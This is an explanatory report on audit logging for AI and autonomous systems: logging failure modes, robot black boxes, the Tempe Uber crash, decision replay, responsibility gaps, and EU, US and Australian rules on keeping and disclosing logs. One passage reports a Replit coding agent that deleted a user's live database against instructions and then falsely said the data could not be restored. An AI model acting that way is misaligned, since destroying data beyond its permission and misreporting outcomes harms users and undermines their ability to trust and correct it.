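Shaw's client software supports both a strict and a permissive setting, and the permissive one is the default. In a test of 17,810 calls, which included crashes of the database, the decision service and a memory store, no call under the strict setting ran without a recorded approval. Under the permissive setting, every call that ran left a decision, a gap marker or both. After the memory store crashed, 65 calls left both because the client gave up waiting just before the service recorded its decision. An auditor who added up approved and unrecorded actions would count those calls twice.

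Stopping when a record can't be saved works only if the system saves the record before acting. Xu's design also saves evidence after sending the action, and does not mark the action as finished without it. When that second save failed, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, though they might already have taken effect. Beshane's prototype stops accepting new records after a failed write, because skipping a record number would leave a gap that nobody could explain later.

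I think whether a system should stop when its log fails depends on how much harm stopping would do. The lender can stop deciding applications for an hour without much harm, and it would be hard to justify refusing people with no record of why. A self-driving car must still brake for a pedestrian when its recorder is full. An attacker who can break the log can halt a system designed to stop, or act without a full record in one designed to continue. A gap marker should therefore alert a person immediately, and the system should store it where the same fault won't reach it. Shaw's software writes the marker to the client's own disk before the action runs, but Shaw didn't test what happens if the client crashes.

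### Who should hold the log, and for how long

The lender needs the full log to answer complaints and fix errors, but it shouldn't hold the only evidence that the log is genuine. A regulator or outside auditor can keep the roots, which are tiny and contain no applications. A separate party can write the second record. Zhao suggests using a mail gateway or the server that issues permissions, and having operators routinely compare its record with the agent's. If the lender uses another company's model, that company may already have copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the researchers' own record exactly.

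The law sets minimum periods for keeping some logs, but an auditor may need them for longer. A lender that deletes its records after a year can't find out whether borrowers repaid their three-year loans, so it can't test equality of opportunity with complete data. If it keeps only monthly totals, nobody can trace an error in the totals back to individual decisions.

### Full records and privacy

A useful audit log is also a detailed file on every applicant, and a second record doubles the number of places that file can leak from. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the check needs and give it its own limits on access and storage time. Beshane's prototype stores fingerprints of requests instead of their text, so an auditor can confirm that a letter is the original if somebody produces it, but can't search the log for insulting letters.

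Beshane notes that a fingerprint doesn't keep a field confidential if the field has few possible values. If a field can contain only "approved" or "refused", anyone who sees its fingerprint can hash both words and see which one matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full text and store it separately from the hash chain. Each event has its own key, so the lender could let an auditor read three applications out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can derive the key for every event in it.

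The same arrangement gives the lender a way to erase someone's data without breaking the chain. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable, but the fingerprints still verify. But destroying one applicant's key isn't enough, because the lender can derive it again from the batch key. By the paper's formulas, it can also derive the batch key from a master secret. To erase one person for good, the lender would have to re-encrypt everybody else's records under new keys and destroy the old secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy data protection law. The fingerprint of the deleted text would also survive, so anyone who guessed the whole application could use it to check the guess.

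## What can a log establish after an accident?

After an accident, investigators use a log to work out what happened, and victims, prosecutors and courts may use it to decide who should be held responsible. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. The device would continuously record sensor data and the system's relevant internal states, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

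### A flight recorder for robots

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and another summarises what the recorder holds. The rest describe the robot's operation and can include sensor readings, camera images, sound, spoken or typed commands, the movements the software commanded and those the motors made. A decision field holds a numerical code and a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

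The decision field and all the sensor fields are optional, so a robot could comply with the draft and record very little of use to an investigator. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record ends with a checksum that exposes accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can recompute the checksum. A hash chain with an outside witness would make edits harder to hide.

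The timing is also coarse. By default, the recorder samples motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. That may be enough for a slow robot in a living room, but a car can go from an empty road to a fatal collision within two or three samples. The draft's sample log also gives the commands "Halt" and "Run" the same timestamp to the millisecond, although seven other records lie between them. This is surely a copying error, but in a real investigation someone would have to work out which command came last.

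In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) want the recorder to include the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the kind of enforcer Arkin's team designed. They expect this to show an investigator exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is realistic for a governor with written rules, because the record would show which rule it applied and which facts it used. Charisi and colleagues are much less hopeful about complex learned systems, where any explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out most of what influenced the decision.

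### From a record to an explanation

A recorder's data needs to be interpreted as part of an investigation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes a four-stage process in which a team gathers information, analyses the facts, draws conclusions and, if necessary, puts remedies in place. For the analysis, it adopts why-because analysis, in which the team links events in a graph and tests each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

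A fictional accident illustrates what a log can establish. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should raise the alarm, but a neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. The robot's black box has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

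The missing entry shows that the robot didn't detect the fall, but not why. The team interviews the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week because the retirement complex required it, and concludes that this had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They also learn that Rose wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, but it would have made no difference because it sent its signal through the same hub. The graph shows two separate accidents: the fall, which the robot didn't cause, and the robot's failure to report it. The team's first recommendation is a backup connection.

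Winfield and colleagues designed this investigation for learning. They point out that aviation separates such inquiries from those that assign blame, so that people speak openly. But under the 2017 proposal, the black box would also help establish accountability. One recorder can serve both purposes, though an employee who expects its contents to reach a prosecutor has less reason to help investigators interpret them.

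### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the crash from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
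|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around her |
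| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned to each type of object. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to follow that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each label change the software treated her as a new object, usually one that was standing still. When it kept one label long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would move along the road.

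Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second if avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. If braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

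The lost history mattered more than the delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber's limits let the braking force build up only gradually, and a rough calculation with those limits suggests that braking at once would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 34. Gentle braking four seconds earlier would have been enough to avoid the collision.

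The investigators needed more than the log to reach these findings. The log shows that the car didn't brake hard during that second, but the investigators learned why from Uber's account of its design. They compared the log's record of the car's speed and movements with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. Volvo's modules held no data on how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, so on that point the investigators relied on data and a playback from Uber.

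Even good data takes time to interpret. Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings two months after the crash. At that point, investigators thought the software had first labelled Herzberg an unknown object and had recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. According to the final report, the radar first labelled her a vehicle, and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

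### Why "bicycle"?

The log records when the classifier assigned each label, but not why. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, because Uber hadn't designed the system to consider people crossing elsewhere. That explains why the software predicted the wrong path, since it didn't assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It is a weak explanation of the labels, because the NTSB also reports that the software could label someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian and predict her path from her speed. In its analysis, the NTSB simply observes that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

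People at Uber had written the rules to discard an object's history and to wait a second, so investigators could ask about those decisions and judge them. The classifier's rules were learned, and nobody had decided that a woman with a bicycle at that angle, in that light, should count as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6. The bicycle, the darkness, or a shortage of similar scenes in the training data may have caused the changing labels, and the logged sequence is consistent with all three explanations.

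To choose between these explanations, investigators would have to run the classifier again. With the original software and the raw sensor data, they could remove the bicycle or brighten the scene and see whether the label changed. This would show which features affected the label in this scene, but finding a general rule would require testing many more scenes.

### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision from a learned model takes four things, which at the lender would be:

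| Needed | At the lender | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The parameters of version 3.2 and the code that prepared its inputs | A newer model may decide differently |
| Full input | Every value the model received, including any credit report fetched that morning | The auditor tests a different application |
| Settings | The approval threshold or, for a language model, its instructions and how much randomness it may use | The same score or text can lead to another decision |
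| Random seed | The number that starts the program's sequence of random choices | A model that chooses at random may choose differently |

The lender's log row records version 3.2, but the version number doesn't help if the lender has deleted the model's parameters. If another company runs the model, the lender may never have had them. The draft standard for robots has the same weakness. Its only version field for the robot is optional, and it has no field for a model's parameters or a random seed. In Tempe, the NTSB could at least identify the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1.

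A model that makes no random choices can be rerun without a seed, but a language model may give a different reply even with the same seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on how many other users' requests the computer is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the order, all 1,000 replies matched.

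An inexact replay can still be informative. Suppose a language model refused an applicant, and 100 replays with different seeds produce 70 refusals and 30 approvals. The auditor can't prove that the recorded refusal is genuine, but learns that chance played a large part in it. One exact replay would have produced the refusal again, and the auditor would not have learned this.

Replays can also test a different system on the same events. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the Tempe sensor data through its September 2018 software, which included several changes. Uber reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This is decent evidence that a better system could have avoided the crash, although Uber ran the test itself, and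 the software included too many changes to show which one helped.

Such a replay is also reliable only until the new software acts differently from the original. If it brakes when the original did not, the later sensor recordings no longer match the car's position, so everything after that comes from a simulation. Similarly, if a replayed software agent sends a tool a query that the original never sent, the log contains no response to it.

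### When an account conflicts with the record

The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that controlled Uber's system just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a video service showed that a programme had been streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and the camera facing her showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Without these records, her account would have been hard to refute.

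Software agents can give false accounts as well. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

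When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. A log of its commands could show that it sent the deletion, when it did so, and whose permissions it used. The backups could show whether the data had survived, but neither source could confirm that the agent had panicked. Like the "reason" field in the lender's log, the agent's explanation is only a lead, and an investigator should compare it with records that the agent didn't write.

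### When the maker holds the data

The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla had a harder time than the NTSB, which had Uber's cooperation. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

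The plaintiffs wanted the detailed data the car had recorded around the collision, but Tesla said it didn't have it. According to The Washington Post's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it* (2025), the plaintiffs hired a specialist who recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. The company's lawyer called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that Tesla had hidden anything.

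The plaintiffs' problem was getting the file at all, so tamper-proofing would not have helped. They succeeded because the car still held traces of the data and they could afford someone who could read them. If the car had burned, or if its data had existed only on Tesla's servers, they might have had to accept the company's answer. A receipt sent to the car's owner whenever the car uploads crash data would at least prove that a file had existed.

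In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

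Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated July 9.

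The recovered data can help establish what the car did in the last seconds before the crash. But much of this dispute is about whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently, and how to divide responsibility between the company and a driver who was looking for his phone. No crash log could settle those questions, which are for a court to decide.

### When nobody has published the record

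Outsiders can't yet establish even the sequence of events behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

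Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

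Some of these positions could be true together. Software can work as designed but recommend striking a school because its map is old, and a person can approve the recommendation without having time to check it. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need to know what information the system held about the building and how old it was, whether any model had proposed or ranked the target, what the warnings contained and who received them, and how long the person who approved the strike had to review it. Some of those facts may be in Maven's logs, but the warnings may have gone through other channels. Until somebody releases the records, there isn't enough evidence to accept either Palantir's denial or the accusation of over-reliance.

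### The responsibility gap

Suppose the records are complete and public. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may still be nobody to blame. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manufacturer determines how it behaves, and the operator can follow the manual or ignore it.
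3. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted, even in principle.
4. When such behaviour causes harm, neither of them had the necessary control, and it would be unfair to blame them.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

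One reply is that people can be responsible for running a risk without predicting the particular harm. Nobody at Uber could have foreseen that the classifier would alternate between "vehicle" and "unknown object" that night. But Uber's operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. I find this reply convincing for Tempe, where the unpredictable labels were dangerous because of decisions people had already made, including those about braking and staffing.

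In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm treats a self-driving car as acting in collaboration with people who supervise it, set its goals and can stop or update it, and so he places responsibility with them. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to share responsibility for a technology while they develop it. They could agree beforehand that whoever deploys a learning machine answers for what it does.

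Such an agreement can guarantee that somebody compensates the victim, but it doesn't show that this person deserves blame, which was Matthias's concern. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the gap exists, partly because there are several ways to hold someone responsible, some of which might even apply to machines. We can correct or withdraw a faulty model, but I doubt that this would satisfy the family of somebody it had killed. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), thinks that the gap does exist and can sometimes be welcome, because it spares people blame for choices in which every option is bad.

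There is also a danger that the wrong person will be blamed for what the log leaves unexplained. Winfield and colleagues' paper on accident investigation cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The records leave little doubt that she was watching her phone, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and that Uber had done too little to address this problem.

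### How far a log narrows the gap

A log helps assign responsibility for an accident by separating what people chose from what a model learned. In the Tempe crash, people's choices turned out to play a large part. If Uber hadn't recorded the labels that the car's software assigned to Herzberg, its engineers could have said that the car never detected her, and nobody could have shown that it had tracked her for more than five seconds.

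A continuous log can also change what people can foresee. Suppose the lender's trained model refuses almost every seasonal farm worker, which nobody intended or expected. Matthias's argument fits the first few refusals fairly well. But if the audit module reports the pattern in March and the lender is still using the model in June, whoever read the report chose to allow the later refusals. Proving that would require the lender to log its alerts as well as its decisions, including who received each alert and what they did next.

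This gives a company an incentive not to check, since it can't be accused of ignoring a warning it never generated. The answer is to hold people responsible for failing to check when they had the means. Uber already had a camera pointed at each operator. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the first lap of the same route that evening, it recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds straight. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed such videos. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

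## What does the law require to be logged and disclosed?

The Tempe investigators could trace the software's changing labels because Uber had built its cars to record them. Newer laws give companies less choice about what to record. But a duty to keep a log doesn't by itself require anyone to read it or show it to a person the system has harmed.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, which include software used to judge people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a system's provider develops it and puts it into use under its own name, while its deployer uses it. A lender in the EU that trained its own model would be both.

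A lender that used only the written income threshold would probably be neither, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) exclude programs that only execute rules people wrote.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
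| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, and to the monitoring that providers and deployers must do (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, wrongly presents much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

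The lender would therefore choose most of the fields in its log. The log could probably satisfy Article 12 without recording sex, ethnicity or repayment, although an auditor needs those to test demographic parity or equalized odds. The article doesn't require a hash chain either.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and AI systems work together, logging inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. Suppose a loan officer must confirm every refusal and confirms each one within two seconds. A log of the model's decisions would look fine, and only a record of the officer's actions would show that nobody was reviewing the refusals. This is a good reason to log the officer's actions, but it is less clear whether Article 12 already requires it, since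 the article mentions such actions only for biometric identification.

Six months is a minimum, and other laws can extend it. US rules require lenders to keep consumer loan applications and related records for 25 months after telling applicants the decision, so neither period would cover the full term of a three-year loan.

Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a continuous audit. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and assess whether the system still complies. But the provider does this itself, under a monitoring plan it designs. The 2026 amendments made the plan more flexible. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template but must issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

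Under Article 73, a serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a lending model could count. The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if somebody has died. Until it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authorities can also demand the logs, but these articles do not give an applicant whom the model wrongly refused access to the report or the logs.

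### The 2026 delay

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

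The delay covers Articles 12, 19 and 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, which keep the general date of 2 August 2026 in the amended wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Those two articles probably have little effect for now, because they concern high-risk systems and the delay also covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

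Some older systems may never come under the logging duties. The Act exempts a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarified the scope of this exemption. If the lender put version 3.2 into service in 2026 and never redesigned it, the lender might still be using it in 2030 with no duty under the Act to keep a log. The exemption could be lost, however, if retraining the model on new loans counts as a significant change.

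### Getting the log through a court

Product liability law gives some injured people a way to obtain the log. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the new law nor the old one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

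The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. A manufacturer could be liable if its agent deletes somebody's family photographs, but not if it wipes a company's customer database. According to the recitals, discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, so the applicants the lender refused can't use this law.

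Suppose instead that a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. If she sues the manufacturer, the procedure is roughly this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness statement.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require a readable presentation of the data, and can restrict who sees trade secrets.
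3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The claimant must still prove that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes this too if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

### When the log is missing

If there is no log to disclose, the result depends on what happened to it:

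| What happened | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has the log and won't hand it over | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the robot to be able to keep a log, and it couldn't | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of harm |
| The manufacturer deleted the log after the legal minimum period | No automatic presumption |
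| Only the shop that was using the robot has the log | No automatic presumption, and national law decides whether she can get it from the shop |

The third case could be common. The pedestrian has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. If the manufacturer keeps its logs for only six months, it may lawfully have deleted the relevant log long before she finds a lawyer. National rules on destroyed evidence might help her, but she would be much safer asking the manufacturer and the shop to preserve it straight away.

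### When the log is complete but nobody can explain it

Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything. The log shows that the robot's learned classifier labelled the pedestrian as a shadow for two seconds, and even the manufacturer's engineers can't explain why.

Nobody has withheld evidence, so that presumption doesn't apply. But the court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the pedestrian would find it excessively difficult to prove and can show that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. She doesn't have to explain those workings or how they make her case harder to prove.

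A woman hit by a robot needs evidence of what the model did, and logs record that well. If the robot labeled her a shadow and drove into her, it probably failed to provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. Logs showing the same mistake on other streets would strengthen her case.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that builds a product capable of learning unexpected behaviour is still liable for any harm that follows. It has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence would be difficult to argue if the manufacturer's own logs already contained several cases of people labelled as shadows.

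Under the directive, victims of the harms it covers can therefore get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. This removes much of the practical worry behind Matthias's responsibility gap.

### Recorders in cars

Rules for vehicles specify the contents of a log much more precisely than the AI Act does. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane on motorways. The car must record when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Each entry needs a date and time, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version in use then. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates to about six months of use.

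This log mainly shows whether the driver or the software was in control. It would have helped little in Tempe, where that was not the main question. The list of events doesn't include how the software classified nearby objects, so a manufacturer could comply fully without recording any of the labels that investigators used to explain Herzberg's death.

New cars in the EU also need an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. EU law lets national authorities use this data only for accident research and analysis, and forbids the recorder to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. Under US law, the recorder's data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. That right doesn't cover everything a car uploads to its manufacturer, the sort of data the plaintiffs in the Tesla case had to fight for.

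### Reasons for moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to users without a lawsuit. When a platform removes or restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or term the post broke, whether software helped to detect the post or decide on it, and how to challenge the decision. Most platforms must then give the user at least six months to complain, and they must not let software alone decide the complaint.

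Most platforms must also send these statements to the public database that supplied the Google Play figures, and the largest must pay for an independent audit every year.

These statements share the weaknesses of the lender's "reason" field. "Breaks our rule on harassment" can accurately describe the post and still omit what led a learned classifier to flag it. The database also has no entries for posts the platform left alone, so an auditor can't use it to calculate what share of each group's posts the platform removes.

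A refused loan applicant in the EU must rely mostly on data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. The applicant can also ask for a copy of her own personal data, which would probably cover most of her row in the log. She has no similar right to other applicants' rows, which she would need to show that the lender treats her group worse.

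### Standards and recommendations

Article 12 doesn't explain in detail how to build a log. Two technical standards are meant to help, but neither is final. One of them, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and a model of the information to record. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached its final draft, where it remained in September. The European edition is planned for publication on 14 June 2027.

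The other standard, EN 18229-1, is a European draft that had reached its public enquiry stage by June. It covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers need for their monitoring, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. If the Commission accepts it as one, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

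Several people have proposed formats for agents' audit trails as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. A company that advertises compliance with such a draft is following a proposal, not a standard. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety, includes a principle of auditability, but it creates no legal duty to keep or disclose logs.

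An Australian parliamentary committee on AI published its final report on 24 November 2026. None of its more than 40 recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible. According to the summary of it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026), the law must be able to hold those people or companies accountable.

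As Neely describes it, the recommendation doesn't require a log. Neely himself argues that a business will need its own record of who authorised the agent, what limits they set and what the agent did. He would require this only where an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises customers, since a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings. This is sensible advice for businesses, but the record would help an injured customer only if a court or regulator could make the business produce it.

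### Keeping, checking and seeing the record

None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to read a decision log continuously. The AI Act comes closest because it requires monitoring, but the companies do that monitoring themselves. The Digital Services Act requires an outside audit once a year.

| Rule | Must somebody keep a record? | Must somebody check it? | Can an injured person see it? |
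|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers must monitor their own systems | Not under the logging articles |
| Product Liability Directive | No, but lacking a legally required log can count against the manufacturer | No | Yes, through a court, if the manufacturer has it |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, of listed events | No continuous check | Depends on national law |
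| Digital Services Act | Yes, a statement for most restrictions | Yes, a yearly independent audit of the largest platforms | Yes, users get the statement about their own post |
| Draft logging standards | Only if a company adopts them | Only if a company adopts them | No |
| Australia's Recommendation 22 | No | No | No |
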